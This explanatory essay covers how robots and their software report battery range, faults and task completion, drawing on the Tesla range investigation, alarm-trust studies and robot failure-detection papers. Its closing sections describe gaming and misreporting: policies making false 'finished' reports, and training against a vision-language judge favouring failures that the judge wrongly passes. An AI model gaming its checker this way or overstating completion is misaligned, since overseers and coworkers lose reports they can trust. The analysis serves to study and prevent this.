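In July 2023, Reuters reported on a dispute over the range displays in Tesla's cars, in an investigation available from Prothom Alo as *Tesla created secret team to suppress thousands of driving range complaints*. A person familiar with an early design of the software told Reuters that, about a decade earlier, Tesla had decided to show drivers "rosy" range projections for a full battery and switch to more realistic ones below 50 percent charge. The person said the instruction came from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and that the cars kept a buffer of about 15 miles after the display reached zero so that drivers would not get stranded.

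If this is right, Tesla chose to show drivers a better figure than its own evidence supported, and drivers who believed it were deceived. But the account of the design rests on one unnamed person, and Reuters could not determine whether Tesla still used such formulas. Other evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the dashboard overstated range in cold weather, whatever the designers intended. Recurrent, a company that analyses electric car data, collected readings from more than 8,000 Teslas in 2022 and 2023, and found that the dashboard estimates did not respond to hot or cold weather and almost always exceeded 90 percent of the official range. The car website Edmunds drove six Teslas past the point where the display showed zero miles left and found no fixed buffer, so drivers could not count on the extra 15 miles.

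The investigation also shows why a report on battery health cannot replace a report on range. Alexandre Ponsin complained that his Tesla Model 3, advertised with a range of 353 miles, was getting 150 miles on a full charge. Tesla told him that remote diagnostics had found the battery in good health. He eventually concluded that nothing was wrong with the car and that Tesla had overstated its range. According to Reuters, Tesla had set up a team to cancel service appointments about range, and in late 2022 managers told the team to stop running diagnostics. One source said that advisers then told "thousands of customers" that their cars were fine without ever checking them. This was overclaiming even if most of the batteries were healthy.

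Neither Tesla nor Musk responded to Reuters's questions. *Tesla drivers lose US class action bid in battery range cases* (Scarcella, 2024) reports that Tesla later called the claims in two owners' lawsuits "unmeritorious". In March 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that those owners had to take their claims to individual arbitration. In Massachusetts, *Memorandum and Order* (Saris, 2025) also sent claims against Musk personally to arbitration, including the allegation that he ordered engineers to inflate the dashboard figures. Neither ruling decided whether the figures were false. The Massachusetts plaintiffs allege that a software update in January 2024 lowered the range shown in many cars. Tesla also cut its advertised ranges that month, but Scarcella notes that a new US testing rule was taking effect, so the cut was not necessarily an admission.

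Regulators have concentrated on advertising. South Korea fined Tesla about $2.1 million in 2023 over ranges on its website, partly because Tesla had not told customers how much cold weather could reduce them. Musk and two local executives acknowledged "false/exaggerated advertising". In the United States, Fortune (2023) reported that the Justice Department had sent Tesla requests and subpoenas on subjects including advertised range. Tesla (2026) stated in its first-quarter report that, to its knowledge, no agency had found wrongdoing in any ongoing investigation. The statement doesn't mention range specifically.

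### What to show a coworker

Tesla drivers could get a second estimate from the navigation system by entering a destination. This estimate accounted for temperature and other conditions, and Recurrent's chief executive, Scott Case, called it more realistic, though still too high. A robot can use the same approach more easily because fleet control already has its destination.

A charge percentage is easy to read, but whether the charge is enough depends on the robot's job. A charge of 35 percent may be plenty for a robot that serves one ward and too little for one that crosses the site. Percentages suit a supervisor who is comparing similar robots, provided that the software calculates them from each battery's present capacity.

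A range with an error margin, such as "3 to 5 km", conveys the uncertainty, but to use it a nurse must know the length of the route, whether the load will shorten the range, and how far the charger is from the destination. Supervisors and technicians are more likely to know this.

"Can finish this task: yes or no" answers the nurse's question directly. The software calculates the answer from the planned route and the actual load, and it should include the trip to a charger afterwards. But a plain "yes" doesn't show how close the decision was. It also goes out of date if someone adds a heavy box or fleet control changes the route, so the robot must check again and withdraw the answer if necessary. When the software can't estimate the route or the load, the display needs a third answer, "cannot confirm".

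The time until the robot must leave is most useful to people who work beside it, such as a packer who needs to know whether there is time to fill another tray. This time depends on fleet control's plans as well as the battery, because fleet control may call the robot away early so that a charger is free later.

For most coworkers, the yes-or-no answer is probably the best default, along with the departure time at places where robots wait for loading. Both depend on the charge estimate, and a wrong "yes" may be harder to notice than a percentage that doesn't fall as expected. The default might need to change if experiments show, for example, that coworkers treat "yes" as a guarantee.

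### How cautious the estimate should be

A "yes" requires a decision about how much risk to accept. Suppose a delivery and the trip to the charger need 11 Ah, and the battery has an estimated 14 Ah. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.5 Ah, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The expected surplus is 3 Ah, with a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 Ah

so the robot has about a 92 percent chance of finishing. If a successful delivery saves 10 minutes and a stranded robot costs 90, the earlier formula for relying on a report gives a threshold of 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9. The robot should answer "yes". For an urgent blood sample, a failure might cost as much as 990 minutes, which raises the threshold to 0.99, and the same robot should answer "no". Fleet control can apply the right threshold only if someone has told it what the robot is carrying.

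An engineer might instead subtract 2 Ah from every charge estimate to be safe. The expected surplus then falls to 1 Ah, the software calculates a 68 percent chance of success, and the robot refuses a load of linen that it would deliver 92 times in 100. If the battery programmer, the range programmer and the site's supervisor each add a margin like this without telling the others, robots may go to recharge with far more energy left than anyone intended.

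Caution prevents harm. A stranded robot can block a corridor or leave a ward without medicines, while an unnecessary trip to the charger usually takes a few minutes. But those minutes add up across a fleet. Robots that return at 30 percent instead of 20 use 70 percentage points of battery between charges instead of 80, so they need about 14 percent more charging trips for the same work.

People also learn to ignore reports that understate what the battery can do. If nurses often see robots refuse jobs and then return with plenty of charge, they may start carrying samples themselves, much as the paper mill operators rejected their controllers. Supervisors who have watched robots keep driving at "0 percent" may send one out when it really is empty.

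The charge estimate should therefore be as accurate as possible, with any safety margin held in a separate reserve that people can see. A robot could show the supervisor its estimated charge and the message "No: keeping 15% to reach the charger". If charger data show that robots keep returning with more charge than they need, the supervisor can reduce the reserve. The supervisor can't do this if only the battery's programmer knows the reserve exists.

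## Detecting faults and deciding when to raise an alarm

A battery estimate can be a few percentage points off and still be useful, but a basic fault alarm is either on or off. It can fail to report a real fault, which is a miss, or report a fault that doesn't exist, which is a false alarm. How often each error happens depends on how the robot checks itself and how much evidence its software requires before raising an alarm.

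### How robots find their own faults

The simplest method is a limit check, which compares a reading with a fixed value. A robot might report a fault whenever a motor draws more than 20 amperes. A limit check misses any fault that leaves the reading within the limit. For example, the motor may draw a normal current when the hospital robot's wheels restart without a command. A fixed limit also doesn't account for what the robot is doing, even though a current that is normal on a ramp can mean a jammed wheel on a level floor.

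Fixed limits did badly in *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025), which tested detectors on robots that move loads with cables. A limit on power caught 29.6 percent of anomalies on average, and it correctly classified only about half of the normal readings because the robots' normal behaviour drifted. A statistical model that kept updating itself correctly classified 95.4 percent of the normal readings. But a model that adapts to gradual change may also treat slow wear as normal.

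Software can also predict what each reading should be and check the difference, called the residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

For a parked robot, the predicted wheel speed is zero, so any measured speed suggests a fault, even if it is far below the robot's speed limit. This is a better check for the hospital robot, but it still fails if the wheel sensor misses the short restarts. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) applied the idea to a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it inspected gauges. A learned model predicted the robot's observations, and the detector treated large prediction errors as signs of trouble. It also sorted known failures into classes so that the robot could choose a suitable correction, and put unfamiliar failures in a separate category.

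A second sensor can reveal that the first is wrong. If the wheel sensor registers no movement but a motion sensor on the frame does, at least one of them has failed, although the robot can't tell which. With three sensors, it can follow the majority. Comparing sensors doesn't reveal faults that affect them all in the same way, such as dust on every scanner or an error in shared software.

In a self-test, the robot operates a part and checks the response. For example, it might apply its brake at start-up and try to turn the wheel against it. A pass shows that the brake worked at that moment. A controller that malfunctions three times in a morning would probably pass a test lasting a few seconds.

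Learned anomaly detectors are trained mainly on recordings of normal operation and flag whatever looks unusual. They can catch faults that no engineer thought of, but they miss faults that look normal and may flag harmless changes. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) tested one on 467 camera images from a robot arm, 96 of which showed an anomaly. The published rates imply that the detector caught 79 anomalies, missed 17 and raised 28 false alarms. In one example, it missed a collision between the arm and a door handle.

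Engineers can instead write a separate check for each problem they expect. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system with checks for missing cables, wrong-sized motors, poor lighting and failed soldering. Engineers could add checks without retraining the robot's controllers, but they had to anticipate each problem first.

Since the methods miss different faults, a robot needs several of them. Each one adds its own false alarms, however. If a healthy robot runs five independent checks, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

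1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Even then, some failures will be partly or wholly undetectable to the robot, as Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) point out in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*.

### An emergency stop that failed

On 24 May 2019, a worker in the United States was labeling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless machine for moving loads. The vehicle's software had previously excluded the area where she was working, but someone had changed it to treat the area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker dislocated and fractured her hip. This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, which cites only a record from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

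The account doesn't explain why the stop failed or when anyone had last tested it. It mentions no earlier sign of trouble, so probably nobody knew of the fault until the coworker needed the stop. A fault like this can stay hidden because a stop button does nothing in normal use. Designers usually wire these buttons so that a cut wire halts the machine, which reveals the fault immediately. But if the button's contacts have stuck together, the circuit appears normal until someone presses the button. VDA's safety state, which shows whether an emergency stop is active, would be the same for a working button and one with stuck contacts.

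Regular tests limit how long such a fault can last. If failures are rare and random, and staff repair each one as soon as a test reveals it, then

share of time out of order ≈ time between tests / (2 × average time to failure)

A stop button that fails once in ten years on average and is tested once a year will be out of order about 5 percent of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to about 0.1 percent. A status screen could show "stop button last tested on Monday" instead of a green light, because nobody knows whether the button has failed since that test.

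After the software change, the vehicle was doing what its program allowed when it set down the pallet, so its motors, brakes and sensors may all have passed their checks. Fault detection compares a robot with its designers' expectations or those built into its software, and it can't reliably reveal that those expectations are wrong. A scanner that detects people might have prevented the injury, and so might a rule requiring someone to inspect an area before the software treats it as free.

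### Choosing the alarm threshold

Many detectors produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and an engineer chooses the score at which the robot raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms. Only a better detector or more evidence can reduce both missed faults and false alarms.

The right balance depends on what each error costs, just as it does when a coworker decides whether to rely on a report. If missing a fault costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the robot should raise an alarm when the probability of a fault, *p*, meets the condition

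*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm takes 5 minutes of a technician's time and a missed fault takes 495, the robot should raise an alarm whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 percent. Many of those alarms will be false, but the threshold is still right as long as people keep responding. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives examples from factory inspection in which different errors matter more. If a test for dangerous bacteria misses contaminated food, consumers could end up in hospital. But where a second inspection would catch missed defects, avoiding false alarms may make more sense, because they cause waste and wear down people's trust in the detector.

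People who receive an alarm need to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how common faults are as well as on the detector:

share of alarms that are real = *df* / (*df* + *a*(1 − *f*))

Here *f* is the share of robots with a fault, *d* is the share of faulty robots that raise an alarm, and *a* is the share of healthy robots that do. Consider a fleet of 200 robots of which 2 are faulty, with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. On average, one round of checks produces 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real alarms and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false ones. The share that are real is

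1.9 / (1.9 + 9.9) ≈ 16%

or about one in six. A detector that most people would call 95 percent accurate is wrong about five of every six robots it flags, because there are 99 healthy robots for each faulty one.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, false alarms 5% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 16% |
| Detects 99%, false alarms 5% | 2.0 | 9.9 | 0.02 | 17% |
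| Detects 80%, false alarms 1% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Needs two positive checks in a row, each 95% and 5% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 78% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, but improving detection barely changes it. Requiring two positive checks seems the best option here, but the figures hold only if the errors in the two checks are independent. A dirty sensor would probably cause the same false alarm twice. An intermittent fault, like the hospital robot's restarts, might disappear before the second check, in which case the robot would never report it. For brakes and other parts where a delay is dangerous, the robot should stop after the first positive check and use the second only to decide whom to call.

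The same arithmetic applies to published test results. About a fifth of the images in the robot arm test showed an anomaly, and 74 percent of the alarms were real. If only 1 percent of the images had shown one, about 10 percent of the same detector's alarms would have been real. The number of alarms also depends on how often the detector checks, so 5 percent per minute would produce far more alarms than 5 percent per shift.

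### What people do with imperfect alarms

Acting on an alarm is called compliance, and carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent is called reliance. One might expect false alarms to weaken only compliance, because they make alarms less believable, and misses to weaken only reliance, because they make silence less believable. Experiments partly support this.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were right in 60 percent of trials. One gave 40 real alarms and 32 false ones but never missed a failure. The other missed 32 of 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

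False alarms weakened compliance. Students who got false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, while those with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Misses did not slow responses to alarms (0.37 seconds), but they weakened reliance. Students whose alarm had misses watched the gauge more and tracked the target less well than those with the perfect alarm.

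False alarms also weakened reliance. That group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even before it did, they tracked the target worse than students who had no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the whole system. An earlier eye-tracking study, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also suggested that false alarms weaken reliance. They drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, but the study was too small to settle the question.

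False alarms are not always worse than misses. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler (2024) reviews in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, people ran a simulated chemical plant. When the share of alarms that were real fell from 90 to 70 percent, people followed alarms without checking about 25 percent less often. Reliance dropped by a similar amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots did better with an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. Misses may matter more to people when the consequences are serious or a false alarm is easy to dismiss.

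Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an alarm must be to be worth having. They compared people's performance with and without automated help. When reliability was below about 70 percent, people did worse on average with the help than without it. Reliability explained 41 percent of the variation between results.

The 70 percent figure can mislead a fleet's designers because reliability here means the share of all cases in which the system is right, whether or not it raises an alarm. In the fleet of 200, the detector correctly classifies 1.9 faulty robots and 188.1 healthy ones, so it is 95 percent reliable even though five in six alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent reliable. In the laboratory, reliability and the share of alarms that are true stay closer together because researchers make faults common,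 as in the joystick experiment, where half of the trials contained one.

Later researchers therefore treat alarms and silences separately and consider whether people can check them. Schuler combined results from 22 studies and found no sudden collapse in trust at any particular reliability. People more often followed alarms without checking as the share of real alarms rose, and more often relied on silence as the share of correct silences rose. They went from mostly checking to mostly relying on the system when about 70 percent of alarms or 60 percent of silences were correct. These figures are rough because only three studies measured how often people checked alarms, and only two measured how often they checked silences.

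People's ability to check an alarm may matter as much as how often it is right. In another chemical plant simulation that Schuler describes, Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored many alarms when few were real and they had no way to verify them. Participants ignored far fewer when they could see the underlying data, even if checking took some effort, but they began ignoring alarms again when their other work became heavier. People also differ in how they respond. In a study by Bliss and colleagues, just under 10 percent of participants either ignored every alarm when 25 percent were real or answered every one when 75 percent were. If half the alarms in a warehouse get a response, some workers may be answering all of them and others none.

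Responding to an alarm can also be dangerous. In December 2015, a worker died at a water bottling plant in Washington State, where driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when they detected an obstacle. According to *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the state's workplace death investigators, known as FACE, loose strips of plastic wrap often set off these alarms. Under the manual's instructions, workers had to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, because the vehicle would otherwise restart as soon as the obstacle was gone. The investigators believe the worker reached under the raised forks to pull out a strip without pressing the stop, and the forks came down on him.

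These alarms were correct, because the plastic was there. In an experiment, the worker's response would have counted as good compliance. But frequent alarms about something trivial may have made it seem routine to reach under a machine that was about to move. Having fewer loose strips, or a vehicle that stayed still until someone restarted it, would have reduced the danger.

### Remedies and what they can hide

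Graded alarms replace a yes-or-no signal with several levels of likelihood, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault". The evidence that they help is modest. Schuler describes an experiment in which Sorkin and colleagues gave six students alarms with either two or four levels. The four-level alarm improved performance only when the students' other task was difficult. In a radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues, graded alarms changed where people looked and how readily they reported enemy submarines, but did not make them better at telling enemy submarines from other objects.

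A likelihood grade doesn't show how serious a fault would be. A 10 percent chance of brake failure might be graded "possible" and listed below a "probable" dirty lens, although the brakes need attention sooner. VDA's four error levels show what the robot can still do, but not how likely the fault is. A supervisor needs to know both likelihood and severity, and the software should rank alarms by combining the two.

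Another option is to state the likelihood as a number, and the choice of number matters. Wang and colleagues found that people used a combat identification aid more appropriately after learning how often its warnings were right. Bagheri and Jamieson instead told people what share of real faults the automation detected, and performance did not improve. The tasks were different, but the detection rate also doesn't measure how likely an alarm is to be right, which is what someone needs to know when it sounds. In the fleet example the detection rate would be 95 percent, which a coworker could easily mistake for the chance that this robot is faulty.

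Counts are easier to understand than percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. The physicians were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given counts. For the fleet, the message could be "Of every 12 robots that raise this alarm, about 2 have the fault."

Telling people how certain or reliable an aid is doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid stated its certainty with every judgement, but people used it much less effectively than pairs of people use each other's opinions. In a simulated warehouse, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people correct or incorrect statements about an aid's reliability before they began, and this made no difference to compliance or reliance. Experience with the aid may have mattered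 more.

A stated likelihood such as "2 in 12" is an average, so it may be too low for a robot with worn wheels and too high for a new one. If technicians repair one of the two faulty robots, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 1 in 11, and "2 in 12" overstates the likelihood of a fault. The software should therefore recalculate the figure from recent inspections, including inspections of some robots that raised no alarm, because otherwise nobody will count the faults it missed.

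Grouping helps when one cause sets off many alarms. If a wireless access point fails and thirty robots lose contact, the supervisor needs one message about the access point, not thirty about robots. But a group can hide an unrelated fault. For example, twelve robots might lose their position after staff rearrange the shelves, and a thirteenth because its scanner has broken. If the software groups all thirteen, the supervisor will blame the shelves for every one. The message should list every robot in the group. Any robot that still has the problem after someone fixes the shared cause should get its own alarm.

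The remaining remedy is to send each alarm to someone who can act on it. A technician can look up a motor's current and find out in five minutes whether the alarm is real, while a nurse can only walk round the robot or wait. The findings on checking support this approach, because people who can verify an alarm are less likely to ignore it. They also suggest that a technician with too much other work may start ignoring alarms again. In the fleet example, checking about 12 alarms at 5 minutes each would take about an hour per round, which is manageable once a day but not once an hour.

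If an alarm about a robot's possibly failing brake goes only to the technician, coworkers will keep walking past the robot. They don't need the diagnosis, but they need to know to keep clear until someone has checked it. Other robots may also need to keep away. In June 2021, an employee at a factory in Grandview, Missouri, was working on a stalled guided vehicle when a second one hit the employee's leg and fractured the shin bone, according to the injury report in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*. An alarm that sends a person to a broken robot should also make fleet control close the area around it to other robots.

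## Reporting that a task is finished

A robot can pass every fault check and still fail at its task. Its motors, sensors and battery may all work while its gripper closes without gripping anything, or it leaves a tray at the wrong ward, or it stops halfway through unloading. A report that a task is finished is a claim about something outside the robot, such as where a box is now, which self-tests don't measure. A state message can therefore list no errors and mark an action as "finished" even if the delivery never happened.

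### Three ways to produce the claim

In the simplest design, a robot follows a fixed list of steps and reports "finished" when it reaches the end. A hospital robot delivering linen might drive to a ward, tip its tray, wait ten seconds and drive away. If a bag snags on the tray, the robot still reports "finished", which is overclaiming because it hasn't checked that the bag came off.

A sensor check gives the robot evidence of the result to report. A weight sensor can show that the bag has left the tray, but not whether it landed on the table or the floor. A scanner that reads a tag on the table can show that the robot was in the right place. Each sensor supports a narrower claim than "delivered", so an honest report would state what the robot checked, such as "load left the tray at ward 4, 14:05".

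Robots that learn their skills from demonstrations are harder to check. Many run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This kind of learned controller, called a policy, may have no output that means "finished". The surrounding software may infer completion because the arm has stopped moving, or use another model to check the images. In some systems a language model plans the job, starts each skill in turn and writes the message to the coworker. If the grasping skill returns "done" whenever its movement ends, the language model may write "I have put the medicine on the table" with no better evidence than the fixed program had.

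Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, produced such a mismatch on a real robot arm. The arm ran a vision-language-action model called π0 and had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. They made the gripper close too early, near the cup, so that its reading suggested a grasp while the cameras showed none. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm carried on to the goal with an empty gripper. Blanking out the readings from the arm and gripper reduced this to 17 of 50 trials, but success in normal runs fell from 70 to 40 percent.

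Li and colleagues call this "false completion". The policy sent no report, so they inferred it from the arm's behaviour. The experiment therefore shows how a false report could arise, not how often robots send one. To address the problem, they added a second model that describes the scene to the policy, including whether the object is in the gripper. In trials where the cup dropped on the way to a box, the success rate rose from 4 in 10 to 8 in 10.

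### How much a checker helps

Consider a policy that succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. If the robot always reports "finished", 10 percent of its reports are false. Now add a checker that passes 95 percent of the successes but also passes 30 percent of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, 855 of the 900 successes pass, and so do 30 of the 100 failures. The share of "finished" reports that are false is

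30 / (855 + 30) ≈ 3.4%

The checker misses almost a third of failures but removes most of the false reports. It withholds the report for 115 attempts, 45 of which succeeded. If the robot retries one of those 45, it may knock over a cup that was already in place.

The 90 percent figure is realistic only for familiar work. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, note that vision-language-action models succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they have seen in training, and in 30 to 60 percent at new ones. The same checker then gives much less reliable reports:

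| Policy succeeds | False reports without a checker | Attempts reported "finished" with the checker | False reports with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 75.5% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 24% |

A coworker who has learned to trust a robot's "finished" reports on its usual jobs could be badly wrong to trust them on a new job, even though the checker hasn't changed.

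### Detectors that read the policy's internal features

A checker can look for signs of failure in the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes as it turns camera images into movements. Most checkers of this kind run while the robot works, so the software can withhold "finished" if an alarm has sounded. Gu and colleagues trained a small network to convert the features into a failure score, using runs they had labelled as successes or failures. In some simulations, features from failed runs clustered together even when the tasks were different. Their checker also raised alarms when a simulated arm missed its grasp and then made the placing motion without the object.

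The detector did less well on a real Franka arm than in simulation. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50 percent. On tasks left out of the detector's training, the best result was 64 percent, compared with an average of 78 percent in simulation. A fleet that often gets new tasks could not rely on this detector alone.

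Internal features also affect whether a false report is honest. If they clearly mark a run as failing and the software still reports "finished", the report deceives anyone who believes it. A "finished" report from the arm with the empty gripper would also deceive people, since the camera images would contradict it. But no part of that system had interpreted the images, so the designer's mistake is closer to failing to check than to lying.

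*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) separates a robot policy's internal features into named signals, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next", so that an alarm comes with an explanation. In simulation with the π0.5 policy, the monitor caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs. The results on a real Franka arm were much less certain. The best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm, on a task of putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, but the main monitors were not clearly better than chance. Operators had stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, which left the monitors little to detect.

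A language model then turns the signals into a short note, following a rule that other designers could copy. If the signal for a grasp never came on, the model must write that the policy did not represent a grasp, and may not state as fact that the bowl was not grasped. This keeps the note within the evidence, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. On the stove task, it was correct in 3 of the 8 cases that the researchers could score.

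Collecting failures for training is slow and can be dangerous, so some detectors learn only from normal runs. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined two signs of trouble. One is how far the internal features lie from those in the training data. The other is disagreement between successive plans. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out part of it and plans again, and repeated contradictions between the new plan and the rest of the old one suggest a failure. They tested the detector on six real tasks with two policies, in about 80 runs each. Scores ranged from 0.63 on a task with cups to 1.00 on a kitchen task. The score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect.

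Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot "confidently stopping or ignoring a language instruction". This is a serious gap for completion reports, because the detector cannot distinguish a robot that stops early after smooth, consistent movements from one that has finished.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

All these detectors need an alarm threshold. Conformal prediction sets it from past successful runs to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit.

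An engineer who wants at most 10 percent false alarms might record 19 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. The threshold is the 18th score. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of all 20 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10 percent. For *n* runs and a limit *α*, the threshold is the score at rank

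⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Several of the robot detectors use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, since a score that is normal while the arm reaches for a cup may be abnormal once it should be holding one.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy it while catching only about 10 percent of failures. The guarantee also stops applying when conditions change. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of five sets of tests.

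Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained failure detectors on successful runs alone for a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The best detectors had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed) of about 74 percent. The researchers then crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or swapped the usual white or gray towel for a green one. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of the methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. New successful runs in the changed setting can supply a better threshold, but a hospital would have to collect them every time something changed.

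Xu and colleagues also noticed that their scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A checker with this weakness might pass the same empty-gripper runs that the policy got wrong.

Engineers can prepare a failure detector for some changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real Franka arm, this separated failures from successes significantly better than the original SAFE method, but it was still far from reliable. For π0, the average F1 score across threshold settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. Labelling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed, although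 a robot that followed that rule would never report a task as finished.

### A second model as judge

Another option is to show a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and ask it whether the robot succeeded. Unlike a detector that reads internal features, the same model can check robots with different policies. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that passed 91 percent of successes and caught 76 percent of failures in the paper's own tests. With the policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time, about 2.8 percent of "finished" reports would be false, slightly fewer than with the checker in the example. But the model would withhold the report for 157 of every 1,000 attempts, including 81 successes.

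Such results do not transfer well to other robots and places. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. It is a 2025 model, so newer ones may do better. Guardian scored 63 percent. On the 11 sources outside its own test sets, it scored 60 percent, while the general model it is based on scored 64 percent. Guardian had apparently learned the look of particular recordings during its specialized training.

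A judge from October 2026 shows a similar pattern. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on 268 new attempts by one model of robot arm. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the judge's ROC-AUC fell from 99 to 89 percent. The underlying model, without Chen's extra training, scored 90 percent on the same 459 attempts.

In FailBench, judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No judge exceeded 60 percent on these assembly tasks. When the evidence was unclear, judges tended to answer "success". In one recording, an apple fell from the gripper and never reached the bowl, yet the judge's written reasoning described it as clearly visible in the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues read such reasoning from only one model and without a fixed procedure,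 so the tendency may be weaker in other models. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene raised the best judge's score by about two points.

Every robot in FailBench was an arm at a table, so the figures may not apply to delivery robots. The judges also used only images, although some of the sources had recorded force or sound. A force or weight sensor would probably help more than a better judge in checking that a part has clicked into place or that a tray is empty.

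### When targets reward the claim

A checker makes a robot's reported completion rate look worse. In the example, the robot without one reports 100 percent, and the robot with one reports 88.5 percent. If a hospital pays its supplier for each "finished" report, or ranks robots by how many they send, removing the checker improves the figure without any more deliveries being made. An engineer who keeps loosening the checker because staff complain about rejected deliveries will get the same result without intending to.

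Training can create the same pressure. In reinforcement learning, a policy makes many attempts, and software adjusts it towards whatever earned the most reward. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that developers already use vision-language models as judges to supply that reward, often treating their verdicts as true. The policy is then rewarded for every attempt the judge passes, even if the robot failed.

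Imagine two policies whose successes pass the judge 95 percent of the time. Policy A succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, and 30 percent of its failures pass. Policy B succeeds in only 70 percent, but its failures look convincing, perhaps because the cup ends up just behind the bowl from the camera's angle, and 80 percent of them pass. Their average rewards are

A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

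B: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905

Training would favour B, although 27 percent of its "finished" reports would be false. The judge's error rate measured before training would no longer apply, because training selects for failures that the judge misses. Developers should therefore not use the same judge both to train a policy and to approve its completion reports.

The robot experiments above do not show this happening. Li and colleagues' policy learned from demonstrations, and they attribute its false completions to overreliance on the arm and gripper readings, not to a reward for claiming success. FailBench shows that judges pass many failures, which makes the problem possible, but it does not measure what a policy learns from those mistakes.

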